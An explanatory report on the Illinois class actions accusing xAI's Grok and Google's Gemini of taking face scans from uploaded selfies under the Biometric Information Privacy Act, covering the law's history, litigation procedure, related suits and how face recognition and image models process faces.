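# The Illinois class action accusing xAI's Grok of violating biometric privacy law

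## Grok, the company behind it and the Illinois biometric privacy law

In November 2026, Illinois resident Scott Wilson filed a proposed class action against xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. No court has yet approved the group he seeks to represent as a class. Wilson alleges that Grok captures scans of users' facial geometry when they upload selfies for it to analyse or edit, in breach of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). The Act lets individuals sue companies that take biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, without written consent. Wilson's allegations are unproven.

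### Grok and its owner

Grok is software that answers typed requests in ordinary language. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying he wanted to build an AI that was "truth seeking" and had a "rebellious streak", according to Fortune (2026). xAI released Grok that November as part of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, according to OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI* (2026). Grok now also has its own website and phone apps.

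Reporters and court papers use several names for the business behind Grok. xAI bought X in March 2025. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI ahead of a stock market listing that O'Brien (2026) described as expected. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* put the value of the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, with xAI accounting for $250 billion of it. Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and its account on X later took the name SpaceXAI. Huo (2026) was using the new name by July, in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. SpaceX remains the parent, as Barmann noted in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). xAI and SpaceXAI are therefore the same business, and xAI is still the more familiar name.

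Two of Grok's features accept photographs from users. One gives written answers to questions about an image the user attaches. For example, a user might attach a selfie and ask which glasses would suit their face. xAI announced this feature in April 2024 with Grok-1.5V, its first model to accept pictures as well as text, and the company's examples included charts, diagrams and ordinary photographs. X users got the feature that October.

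To make a simple edit in Grok, a user uploads a photo, types the change they want and gets a new image back. In December 2024 xAI announced Aurora, an image generator that can start from a user's own photo, and editing reached Grok's users during 2025. Grok Imagine, which xAI launched in August 2025, can also turn a still picture into a short video.

People use Grok's image editing for everyday purposes. Cesar Padilla, another Illinois resident, brought a separate suit over Grok in October 2026, a month before Wilson. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reported that Padilla says he uploaded selfies and asked for various images, including a professional headshot. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* also described users who upload photos of their faces to generate edited images. A headshot is useful only if it still looks like the person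 who sent the selfie, so the edit has to preserve the likeness. The main technical question in the dispute is whether this involves scanning the geometry of the face.

Grok's image editing has also drawn suits over sexualised deepfakes, but those suits rest on other laws. They include the California class action *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026) and the actions by two state attorneys general that Scripps News covered in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

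### Why Illinois passed the act

The bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a San Francisco payments company, led Illinois to pass BIPA. The company's system scanned a shopper's fingerprint at the till, matched it to one on file and charged the shopper's bank account. Illinois was among its test markets, and customers of Jewel-Osco supermarkets and Shell petrol stations had signed up. The company went into bankruptcy in late 2007 and stopped verifying payments in March 2008. That May, Representative Kathy Ryg, who presented the bill in the Illinois House, told colleagues that thousands of customers were wondering what would happen to their biometric and financial data. No Illinois statute settled that question, and creditors may want to sell a bankrupt company's database because it is an asset.

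In the act's opening findings, the legislature reasoned that people can replace a leaked Social Security number but not a leaked fingerprint. It concluded that someone whose fingerprint leaks has no recourse, faces a higher risk of identity theft and is likely to avoid biometric transactions afterwards. It also noted that large companies had chosen Chicago and other places in Illinois to test finger scans in grocery shops, petrol stations and school cafeterias. The act took effect in October 2008.

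These worries apply only loosely to a chatbot. Pay By Touch took fingerprints to recognise customers on their next visit, whereas a Grok user who wants a better headshot isn't trying to prove who they are. But the legislature did not limit the act to payments or fingerprints, and Wilson's case depends on the act's wording.

BIPA protects biometric identifiers and biometric information, and Inside Privacy quotes both definitions. A biometric identifier is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". Biometric information is information based on such an identifier and "used to identify an individual". The statute excludes photographs, as AI Standard of Care notes, so Wilson cannot win merely by showing that xAI received selfies. As Oberoi explains in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*, a company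 must give written notice of the purpose and duration and obtain written consent before it collects either kind of data. Further duties govern storage, sharing and deletion. The act applies to private companies but not to state or local government.

### The right to sue

Most states that regulate biometric data leave enforcement to a public official. In Texas, only the attorney general can bring a case, according to AI Standard of Care. Texas filed its first suit under the statute in 2022, against Meta, more than a decade after passing it. Washington's 2017 biometric statute also leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

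Section 20 of Illinois's BIPA lets "any person aggrieved by a violation" sue. A plaintiff who wins can collect lawyers' fees and statutory damages, which are fixed by law and require no proof of financial loss. One person's damages would rarely justify suing a large technology company, but the combined damages for a class of several hundred thousand people give lawyers good reason to take the case without charging the client up front.

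Few people used the act's private right to sue at first. In 2015 Illinois residents sued Facebook and the photo-printing service Shutterfly over software that recognised faces in pictures, extending the act's use from store checkouts to personal photos. Cities 92.9 now puts the number of such class actions in the thousands. During the deepfake uproar of early 2026, Biometric Update was already suggesting BIPA as a "sharper legal tool" against Grok's image features because it combines the consent rule with a private right to sue.

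Until the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in 2019, it was unclear how much harm a plaintiff had to have suffered to sue under BIPA. Stacy Rosenbach had bought her 14-year-old son, Alexander, a season pass to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois. When he arrived on a school trip in 2014, the park took his thumbprint to activate the pass. Neither of them had received written notice or signed anything. Rosenbach claimed only that the park had taken the print without doing what BIPA required, not that anyone had stolen or misused it.

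Six Flags replied that a violation alone did not make anyone "aggrieved", and an intermediate appeals court agreed that a plaintiff had to show some further injury. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The state's courts had for about a century treated a person as aggrieved when someone infringed that person's legal rights, and the justices presumed that legislators knew this in 2008. They also pointed out that the legislature had expressly required actual damage in other statutes, such as the consumer fraud law, but not in BIPA.

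The court also considered the purpose of BIPA, which is to give people control over their biometric data by letting them refuse before a company collects it. A company that fails to give notice takes away that choice, and the court regarded the loss as a real injury in itself. It added that making people wait for identity theft before they could sue would defeat a law meant to prevent such theft, since a fingerprint cannot be replaced.

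Under *Rosenbach*, Wilson doesn't have to prove harm, which would otherwise be very hard. He doesn't have to show that he lost money or that a faceprint (a list of numbers computed from a face so that it can be compared with others) leaked from xAI's servers. He still has to show a violation, and the ruling doesn't help him prove that Grok scanned anything, because Six Flags had plainly taken a thumbprint and the dispute in that case was about harm.

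### How a class action proceeds

A class action starts with a complaint, in which a named plaintiff describes what happened to them and defines the group they want to represent. Wilson's case, filed in November 2026, is at this stage, so the class is only proposed. Padilla's earlier suit makes a broadly similar accusation against Grok. When proposed classes overlap, judges often combine the cases or pause one so that two courts don't decide the same claims.

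A defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the plaintiff's factual allegations, even if true, would not amount to a breach of the law. In federal court, a defendant has 21 days after receiving the complaint to respond, or 60 if it agrees to skip formal delivery. Disputes over which court should hear the case also tend to arise at this stage.

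Many suits under the Illinois biometric privacy law end in dismissal. In *Martell v. X Corp.*, a 2024 case against Musk's social network, the plaintiff objected to software that converts images into short codes called hashes to screen for nudity. The judge dismissed the claim because the plaintiff had not alleged that the hashes identified the people in the photos, Inside Privacy reported. A trial judge also dismissed a suit over a gallery app on Samsung phones that groups pictures of the same person by facial geometry. The plaintiffs appealed to the federal appeals court in Chicago, whose opinion appears in FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*. Meta has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a case about AI training. It argues in part that the plaintiffs cannot show their own photos were used, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training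 Claims*.

If the complaint survives, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents, question witnesses under oath and hire experts. Discovery would matter a great deal in a case about Grok, because the outcome depends on what xAI's systems compute from a face, what they keep and for how long. A user sees only the selfie uploaded and the picture returned. Until discovery, a plaintiff can do little more than infer the rest, and the company has no general duty to explain it. Either side can afterwards ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

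Class certification is a court's decision to let a case go ahead for the whole group. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that the class is too large for its members to sue together by name, that they share common questions of law or fact, that the named plaintiff's claim is typical of theirs, and that the plaintiff and the lawyers will represent them properly. In a suit for money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be the better way to resolve the dispute.

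Software cases tend to suit this test because the same program handles everyone's photo and most users saw the same terms. Questions that differ from person to person are harder, such as who was in Illinois at the time and whose face was in the picture. Illinois judges have often been willing to certify classes anyway. State and federal courts both did so in 2025 over defendants' objections, the National Law Review reported.

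Certification changes the bargaining because the company then faces the claims of everyone in the class who doesn't opt out, instead of one person's claim. Most cases that get this far settle. Many settle earlier, and the judge then certifies a class for the purpose of the settlement. Either way, the judge has to approve the deal as fair after class members have had notice and a chance to object. In October 2025, an Illinois court approved an $8.75 million settlement covering about 660,000 students, whose face or voice models an education technology company had allegedly collected, according to the National Law Review.

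Even a case that is going well for the plaintiffs can take years. Bilyk (2026), in *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, reported in June that a federal judge in East St. Louis would let a BIPA class action against Apple advance, with a potentially massive payout. BIPA class actions rarely go to trial. The first to reach a jury was a truck driver's suit against the railway BNSF over fingerprint scans at its rail yards, in October 2022, fourteen years after the act took effect.

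## What the lawsuit alleges, and similar suits over AI photo editing

Wilson's central accusation is that Grok captures face scans from the selfies people upload, but little else is known about his complaint. The court, case number, exact filing date and Wilson's lawyers are unknown. It is also not known whether he sued anyone besides xAI, what he uploaded and asked Grok for, whom the proposed class would cover or what relief he wants. xAI is not known to have responded.

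It is also unclear which parts of BIPA Wilson relies on, and that affects what he would have to prove. Section 15 of the act contains five separate duties, lettered (a) to (e), and a plaintiff can sue under any of them:

- Section 15(a) requires a company that holds biometric data to publish a schedule for deleting them.
- Section 15(b) requires notice and a written release, meaning informed written consent, before a company collects the data.
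- Section 15(c) bars a company from selling the data or otherwise profiting from them.
- Section 15(d) limits when a company may share them.
- Section 15(e) sets a standard for keeping them secure.

The accusation that Grok "captures" scans fits section 15(b), which lists capturing among the ways a company can obtain biometric data. A 15(b) claim concerns what happens when a user uploads a photo. Most of the other subsections would require Wilson to allege something that happened later, such as xAI keeping the scans or passing them to another company.

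Wilson's complaint reportedly covers analysis as well as editing, and analysis may be harder to bring within the act. When Grok edits a selfie, it returns a picture of a recognisable person, which suggests that the software recorded something about the shape of the face. When Grok answers a question about a selfie, it returns only text. Advice on which glasses would suit someone implies that the software registered the face in some way, but naming a plant in the background does not. A court could conclude that editing involves a face scan and analysis does not, in which case people who only asked questions about their photos would have no claim.

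### Padilla's earlier suit against Grok

Padilla's complaint, which MediaPost reported on 12 October 2026, alleges that Grok automatically "captured biometrics" from the selfies he uploaded for his headshot and other images. It also alleges that xAI collected and retained faceprints without first getting users' written consent. Law360 reports that the October suit is in an Illinois federal court and that it accuses xAI of both collecting and storing biometric data.

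The allegation about storage matters because BIPA regulates collecting and possessing biometric data separately. If Grok computed a faceprint, used it for one edit and erased it a second later, Padilla could still argue that xAI had captured it without consent, but his complaint about deletion would be much weaker. If xAI kept the faceprint, it would need a published schedule for destroying it.

Padilla may be able to show that xAI kept his selfies, for example if they still appear in his chat history, but BIPA excludes photographs. He would need evidence from discovery to show that a faceprint existed and that the company stored it.

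| | Wilson | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Court | Unknown | Federal court in Illinois |
| Photos at issue | Selfies that users upload | Selfies that users upload, including his own |
| Use of Grok | Analysis and editing | Creating edited images, including a headshot |
| Data allegedly taken | Scans of facial geometry | Faceprints |
| Alleged storage | Unknown | Yes |
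| BIPA subsections | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rulings | None known | None known |

The difference between "scans of facial geometry" and "faceprints" may be only in wording. Wilson's phrase closely follows BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier, while "faceprint" does not appear in the act. Both men would still have to show that what Grok computed meets that definition.

The scope of the two suits could matter more. If both plaintiffs propose to represent Illinois residents who uploaded selfies to Grok, their classes will mostly overlap. But someone who uploaded a selfie only to ask a question about it might be covered by Wilson's accusation but not Padilla's.

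Wilson and Padilla's claim is about what Grok's software did to produce pictures from photos that users chose to give it. They could win even if every picture it returned was flattering and private. The deepfake suits raise a different complaint. KQED described one plaintiff, identified as Ohio Doe, who posted a photo on 1 January and said that Grok created and published at least six altered images of her over the next two days. She objects mainly to those images.

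The idea of applying biometric law to Grok came out of the deepfake scandal. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *Grok's image processing feature is a mass violation of biometric privacy laws* relayed an argument that every Grok deepfake required extracting someone's biological characteristics from an uploaded image. By that reasoning, each of the roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour that one researcher had counted involved biometric processing. The argument depends on a claim Wilson and Padilla have to prove, that software cannot edit a picture of a face without taking biometric data from it.

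### Adams v. Google

Google was already facing a similar suit over its chatbot, Gemini. John Adams, an Illinois resident, sued in Cook County Circuit Court, the state trial court in Chicago. According to Cities 92.9, he says he uploaded a close-up of his face in late 2025 and, like Padilla, wanted a professional portrait, in his case for LinkedIn. He told Gemini that he was not balding and asked it to put him in a suit, make his hair neater and more realistic, and tone down the dark areas under his eyes. Gemini produced many edited photos.

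Adams alleges that Google scanned his face to make the edits and never got his written consent. He also alleges that the company failed to tell users properly how it would collect, store, use and eventually destroy the scans. These allegations correspond to the duties in sections 15(b) and 15(a). He seeks statutory damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. His lawyers, from the Chicago firm McGuire Law, want to represent potentially thousands of Illinois residents who have used Gemini since its release.

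Adams's accusation that Google scanned his face depends on an inference from Gemini's edits. Like Grok's, those edits had to preserve the user's likeness, so the software must have used some information about how Adams looked. His case treats extracting that information as a face scan. Google can dispute that this amounts to scanning his facial geometry, since a program might reproduce a face's appearance without measuring it.

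Some of Adams's requests support the inference better than others. A program could put a man in a suit without altering his face, since the change is mostly below the neck. Lightening the skin under his eyes requires the program to locate the eyes somehow. Even that isn't proof, because locating eyes is much simpler than recording what distinguishes one person's face from another's. Digital cameras have long detected faces to focus on them, without recognising anybody.

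Legal Newsline's *Google Gemini face scans violate IL biometrics law* emphasised that Adams willingly uploaded the photo and asked for the changes himself. Under BIPA, a company needs a written release to scan a person's face, even if that person agreed to hand over the photo. If Gemini did scan Adams's face, his request for a better headshot would not by itself supply that release.

Earlier plaintiffs made the same argument about virtual try-on tools, which let shoppers see make-up or glasses on their own faces. In 2024 a federal judge in Chicago certified a class of Illinois users in one such case against Amazon. Those shoppers had also chosen to use the tool, but their case was easier to explain because a try-on program has to place lipstick or frames precisely on the face and keep them there as the shopper moves.

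Cities 92.9 raised a broader objection to BIPA litigation: no suit under the act has established real harm from an improper scan. Adams received his pictures and has apparently lost nothing. That doesn't defeat his claim under *Rosenbach*, the Six Flags thumbprint case, but it helps explain why companies consider these suits out of proportion to the injury, especially when a class could include everyone in the state who has edited a selfie.

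Google had not responded to the complaint when Cities 92.9 reported on it. The case has since moved to the federal court in Chicago. In late May 2026, the AI litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed the case before Judge Sunil Harjani on a map titled *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies*. There is no known ruling on whether Gemini's edits involve a face scan. If Harjani rules on that question before a judge does in either Grok case, his decision wouldn't bind that judge, but both sides would cite it.

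### Flora v. Prisma Labs

A phone app called Lensa drew a comparable suit in 2023, before photo editing became a standard chatbot feature. Its maker, Prisma Labs, sold sets of "magic avatars", stylised portraits of the customer that became a craze in late 2022. A customer uploaded ten to twenty selfies, and Lensa used them to adjust a copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion until it could draw that person in different styles.

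The plaintiffs accused Prisma of breaching all five subsections of section 15, according to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*. They alleged that the company had no proper written policy for destroying biometric data, took facial geometry from selfies without the required notice or written release, profited from the data, and used the geometry to train the model that produced the avatars. They also called its privacy policy vague.

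Lensa looks like an easier legal target than Grok. It needed many pictures of the same person to adjust its model so that the model could draw that person in new settings. The adjusted model therefore had to hold information about that person's appearance, at least until the avatars were finished. An ordinary edit in Grok starts from a single photo and may leave nothing behind except the original and the new picture. The Grok plaintiffs can't yet say whether it leaves anything else.

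In August 2023, Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, sent the Lensa case to arbitration because the app's terms of use contained an arbitration clause. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Breyer did not decide whether Prisma had broken the law, so the case gave later courts no ruling on whether generating a portrait from selfies involves a face scan.

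### Uploads and training data

Claims about users' uploads differ from claims that a company trained its models on people's photos or voices, although BIPA can apply to both. Wilson, Padilla and Adams complain about how a company's software handled photos that users gave it for a particular purpose. An upload plaintiff can usually produce the photo, the request and the result. In a training case, the company has typically built its model from pictures or recordings gathered in bulk, often from the public web. The plaintiff may never have used the product and must first show that their own photo or voice was in the collection. Meta is raising that objection in a training case, Law360 reported. Upload plaintiffs, however, have generally accepted the product's terms, so the company can argue that they consented or agreed to bring disputes elsewhere. The remedy may also differ, because a company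 can delete a stored faceprint fairly easily, but removing one person's data from a finished model may require retraining it.

Most BIPA suits against AI companies have been about sound. ChatGPT Is Eating the World mapped twelve of them in May 2026, several months before Padilla sued xAI, and at least ten concerned voices or songs. Of the exceptions, Adams's suit most resembles the Grok cases. The map was incomplete, showing only three of the nine class actions that a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors had filed over three days that month. Capitol News Illinois reported that the group accused Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others of "stealing" their voices to train AI.

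Their suit against Google over AI training invokes sections 15(a) to (e) of BIPA. The plaintiffs also rely on Illinois's right of publicity law, which restricts the commercial use of a person's identity, and on two statutes against deceptive business practices, according to Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026). In Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), they allege that Meta took in hundreds of thousands of hours of speech and extracted the speakers' voiceprints to build its audio models.

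The accusation against ElevenLabs, which sells software that can clone a voice from a short sample, goes further. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) argues that the voiceprint is the product itself, because customers pay for the features that make a voice recognisable as one person's. The Grok plaintiffs would have trouble making the same argument about faces, because Grok's users want a picture, and any faceprint would be something the software made while producing it.

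Musicians account for four of the suits on the map. They allege that AI music-generator companies such as Suno and Uncharted Labs illicitly took voiceprints from their songs, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. All four suits also include copyright claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lawsuits v. AI companies*. In one, musicians accuse Google of copying millions of songs and lyrics to build its music generator Lyria 3, according to Law360's *Kogon et al v. Google, LLC* (2026). That suit is before Judge Harjani, who also has Adams's case, so Harjani may have to apply BIPA to both an upload claim and a training claim against the same company.

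An earlier suit, *P.M. v. OpenAI* (2023), was mainly about wiretapping and computer fraud, but it included a BIPA claim by a group of Illinois plaintiffs, as Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* explains. They objected to OpenAI's alleged use of photos of faces from the web to train its image generator, DALL-E. The plaintiffs dropped the case within months, so the court never ruled on the BIPA claim.

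A suit against Google over a set of Flickr photos has got further. IBM had compiled the photos and added measurements of the faces in them, to help researchers make face recognition work better on a wider range of people. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk sued Google for using the collection. In December 2024, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the federal court in northern California found that they had adequately alleged that Google collected their biometric information without informed consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024). She rejected another claim, that Google had illegally profited from that information. The ruling is encouraging for people suing over training data, but it helps Wilson and Padilla less, because IBM had attached facial measurements to the photos, while they have to show that xAI's software takes such measurements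 at all.

A company can also train its models on photos that users upload to its chatbot, and the same selfie could then support both types of claim. It is unclear whether Wilson or Padilla accuses xAI of doing this. Plaintiffs suing Meta have tried to cover both possibilities. Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* that the company allegedly extracted biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photos for a facial recognition system intended for its smart glasses. The law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma announced a suit making much the same accusation, and its proposed classes also include people whose images reached Meta's generative AI models through prompts.

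BIPA suits over AI also involve people who neither used a product nor had their data taken for training. In November 2025, Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting hosted by an Illinois organisation. In the *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), she accuses the meeting recording and transcription company Fireflies.AI of collecting biometric data from participants' voices without authorisation. She wants damages and the permanent deletion of the data. Photo editing can create the same problem. If someone uploads a group picture to Grok and asks for a better background, xAI also receives the faces of friends who may never have opened Grok or accepted its terms.

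## What a chatbot's software does with a photograph of a face

Software can edit a selfie in more than one way, but the suits over Grok and Gemini treat an edited selfie as the product of a face scan. Face recognition software, the kind that unlocks phones, reduces a face to a faceprint to tell one person from another. A general image model turns the whole photograph, including the background, into numbers to describe or redraw it. Much of the dispute depends on which of these Grok resembles, though some photo editors combine both.

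### Face recognition, step by step

A typical face recognition system does five things with a photograph:

1. It finds the face and draws a box around it.
2. It locates landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.
3. It rotates, resizes and crops the picture so that the landmarks sit in standard positions.
4. It computes a faceprint from the cropped picture.
5. It compares that faceprint with one or more stored faceprints.

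According to MediaPost, Padilla's complaint alleges that Grok captured his biometrics through an automatic locating step, which sounds like the start of this sequence. Recognition is less accurate if the software skips the early steps. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested a recognition system called AdaFace on photos of public figures. AdaFace caught 99% of the pairs of photos that showed the same person when the faces were tightly cropped, but 77% when the background was left in.

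A neural network, software that learns from examples, computes the faceprint. AdaFace and a similar network, ArcFace, each produce a list of 512 numbers. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) explains that such networks learn only from pictures of faces, each labeled with the person's identity. Training pushes the lists for one person's photos closer together and the lists for different people further apart. The network ends up with whatever numbers best separate people, so none of the 512 is simply a measurement such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes.

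To compare two faceprints, the software usually calculates their cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of the two lists multiplied together:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Systems often scale every faceprint to length 1, so the division is unnecessary. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

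Suppose a faceprint had only two numbers and the system had stored (0.6, 0.8) for a customer. A new photo gives (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Another photo gives (0.8, −0.6), and the similarity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the system accepts any score of 0.5 or more, it treats the first photo as the customer and the second as someone else.

Rubab and colleagues tested ArcFace on celebrity photos taken from the front and the side. Two pictures of the same person scored 0.49 on average, and pictures of different people scored 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 would miss around half the true matches in these photos. Sony and colleagues describe one pair that AdaFace counted as a match with a score of about 0.30. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but also accepts more false ones. The best systems now make few errors of either kind. In US government tests that Sony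 and colleagues cite, the leading system missed 0.07% of true matches between visa-style photos while wrongly accepting one in 10,000 pairs of strangers.

A faceprint of 512 numbers takes up only about two kilobytes in a common format, but it can reveal some of a person's appearance. Rubab and colleagues applied a simple mathematical conversion to faceprints from ArcFace and similar systems, then fed them into ordinary image generators. Across seven traits, including beards, glasses and age group, the resulting portraits matched the original photos 76–83% of the time, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces. The portraits did not look enough like the person to pass a face recognition check.

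### How a general image model reads a selfie

A chatbot that accepts pictures starts by cutting the whole picture into small squares called patches. It doesn't need to look for a face at all. For example, cutting a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 16-pixel patches makes 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches. Companies choose different sizes. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides the same picture into 1,024 patches. An older xAI guide for developers, in a copy hosted by Apidog, describes tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, each becoming 256 units of input for the model. With a limit of six tiles plus one extra, a photo would take up at most 1,792 units.

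A part of the model called the vision encoder then turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model can use. The encoder works in layers, each of which mixes information between patches. A patch of dark pixels might be part of an eyebrow or a coat, and the surrounding patches help the encoder distinguish between them.

OpenAI trained CLIP, an encoder it released in 2021, to match each of 400 million pictures with its accompanying text. The company did not train it specifically to tell people apart, although many captions on the web contain names.

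To answer a question about a selfie, the model combines the picture's embeddings with the words of the question and predicts the answer piece by piece. If the face fills a quarter of the picture in the 4,096-patch example, about 1,024 embeddings describe it, along with the lighting, the expression and any glasses. Unlike a face recognition system, the model has no single list of numbers set aside for the person's identity.

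The encoder may still capture facial structure. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether general encoders, without further training, could match regions of one person's face to the same regions of someone else's. One encoder, DINOv3, matched noses correctly 97% of the time and mouths 92%. Its overall score was 82%, compared with 68% for CLIP and 23% for weighted random guessing. CLIP was particularly weak on eyes and eyebrows.

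Even if Grok's code had no step for locating facial landmarks, Grok could still encode the positions of a user's facial features. A general image encoder can learn the layout of a face, just as it can learn the layout of a car, as a by-product of learning about pictures.

### How an editor keeps a likeness

An image editor has to produce a new picture that still looks mostly like the old one. Some editors build the picture as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each piece from those before it. Others start from random visual noise and remove the noise in stages. Either way, the model can take the embeddings of the user's photo as input alongside the typed instruction and use them throughout the process.

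Developers can train such a model on many examples, each containing a picture, an instruction and the picture that should result. Training penalizes changes that the instruction didn't call for, so the model learns to copy the remaining details, such as a mole or the pattern on a scarf. It can reproduce the mole without identifying the person or calculating a separate faceprint.

An edit that doesn't change the face, such as replacing the background, is easier still. Turning someone's head is much harder because the model has to generate the parts of the face that the photo doesn't show.

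*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) compared image editors using photos of about 300 people. It used a face recognition network to score how closely the people in the edited pictures resembled their other photos. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which works from the photos supplied with each request, averaged 0.68 for edits. When the same picture was edited repeatedly, its score fell from 0.71 to 0.53 after the fourth edit, because each edit started from the last result and small changes to the face accumulated.

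The researchers computed these faceprints themselves, so a score doesn't show whether an editor uses face recognition. An editor could score high without using it, or score low because it used a faceprint badly.

Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a different approach. Its software makes a lasting identity profile from several photos of a person, then uses that profile in later edits, while GPT-Image-2 or another model generates the images. With the profile, the score fell only from 0.79 to 0.70 over the same number of edits. The company has a commercial interest in that comparison, but its product is clear evidence that some editors store information about a particular person's appearance. Ren and colleagues call for consent, access controls and a way to delete the profile.

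Other editors run a face recognition network on the user's photo without necessarily keeping the result. *Arc2Avatar* (2025) describes one such generator, Arc2Face. The software aligns and crops the face, ArcFace computes its 512 numbers, and the software converts them into a form that steers the image generator Stable Diffusion. This process covers the first four steps of face recognition but omits the comparison with a stored faceprint.

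*InstaFace* (2025) presents an image editor that needs only one photo and combines the output of a face recognition model with that of a general vision-language model. The method in *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (2025) uses ArcFace to keep a person recognisable while changing their expression. It can also use the original photo's pixels directly to preserve the background.

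Developers can also use face recognition during training and leave it out of the finished product. *PixelSmile* (2026), another expression editor, used ArcFace in training to compare the faces its model generated with the correct ones, and penalized the model when the two faceprints differed. The finished editor doesn't need to compute that penalty when someone uploads a selfie. If xAI had trained Grok this way, it could have an ArcFace-style network in its code without ever running it on Padilla's photos.

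### What xAI has published about Grok

xAI has described its first image generator in the most detail. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) calls Aurora an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network". Autoregressive means that it predicts a picture piece by piece, in the same way that a chatbot predicts text. A mixture of experts is a network divided into parts, only some of which work on any given piece. xAI trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet, with text and pictures mixed together.

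This description fits an editor that copies a likeness from the photo without computing a faceprint, but it doesn't rule out an added face recognition network. The description is also two years old, and Grok's users now have a newer model.

In August 2026 xAI released that model, Imagine Image 2.0, on Grok's website and phone apps. According to xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), it "preserves what you put in across generations and edits" and accepts up to five pictures at once. A "magic wand" changes only the area the user points at. xAI also offers a ready-made template for professional headshots, the kind of picture Padilla says he asked for. The company says each template comes with its workflow already configured, but doesn't say what the headshot workflow contains. The template could be just a well-written instruction, or it could include processing designed for faces.

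The company's documentation for outside developers is similarly brief. xAI's *Image Overview*, last updated in May 2026, shows a developer sending a picture and an instruction to the editing model and getting a link to the result. To ask a question about a picture, the developer sends both to a Grok chat model. The documentation describes no separate step for measuring faces in either process, but it only explains what developers send and receive, and the company could run other programs on the picture in between.

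Content moderation might use such a program. xAI tells developers that images are subject to a content policy review but doesn't explain how the review works. A filter meant to block pictures of certain people could use face recognition even if the image editor did not. A filter that estimates whether someone is a child could analyse a face without identifying the person. There is no public evidence that xAI uses either kind of filter.

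xAI has not published the design of Grok's current vision encoder or said whether Image 2.0 is built on Aurora. It is also not public whether any face detector or recognition network runs on uploads, whether xAI used one in training, or which of the numbers computed from a photo its servers save. Retention of the photos themselves is a separate matter.

In January, Biometric Update relayed an argument that every Grok deepfake involves extracting biometrics. The argument came from a blog post by a compliance company, Captain Compliance, and the Biometric Update article gave no technical support for it. The available evidence does not establish the claim, though nothing xAI has published shows that it is false.

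### Whether general models can recognise faces

Even if Grok has no face recognition network, its ordinary embeddings might contain enough information to tell people apart. Researchers have tested this with other models by asking a chatbot whether two photos show the same person, or by taking the embeddings out of a model and comparing them directly.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) showed each model two faces and told it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they belonged to the same person. Each dataset had 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person, so guessing would score about 50%. The best general model on average was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares it with a dedicated face recognition network.

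| Test photos | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, photos from the web (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Same people at different ages (CALFW) | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Different head positions (CPLFW) | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Celebrities, front and side views (CFP-FP) | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Photos 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | 66.0% | 98.3% |

Many of the other models did little better than guessing. Larger models weren't always more accurate. The version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 79% on the public figures, ten points below the version with 7 billion. A low score can mean that the encoder lost the relevant detail or that the chatbot couldn't use detail the encoder had kept.

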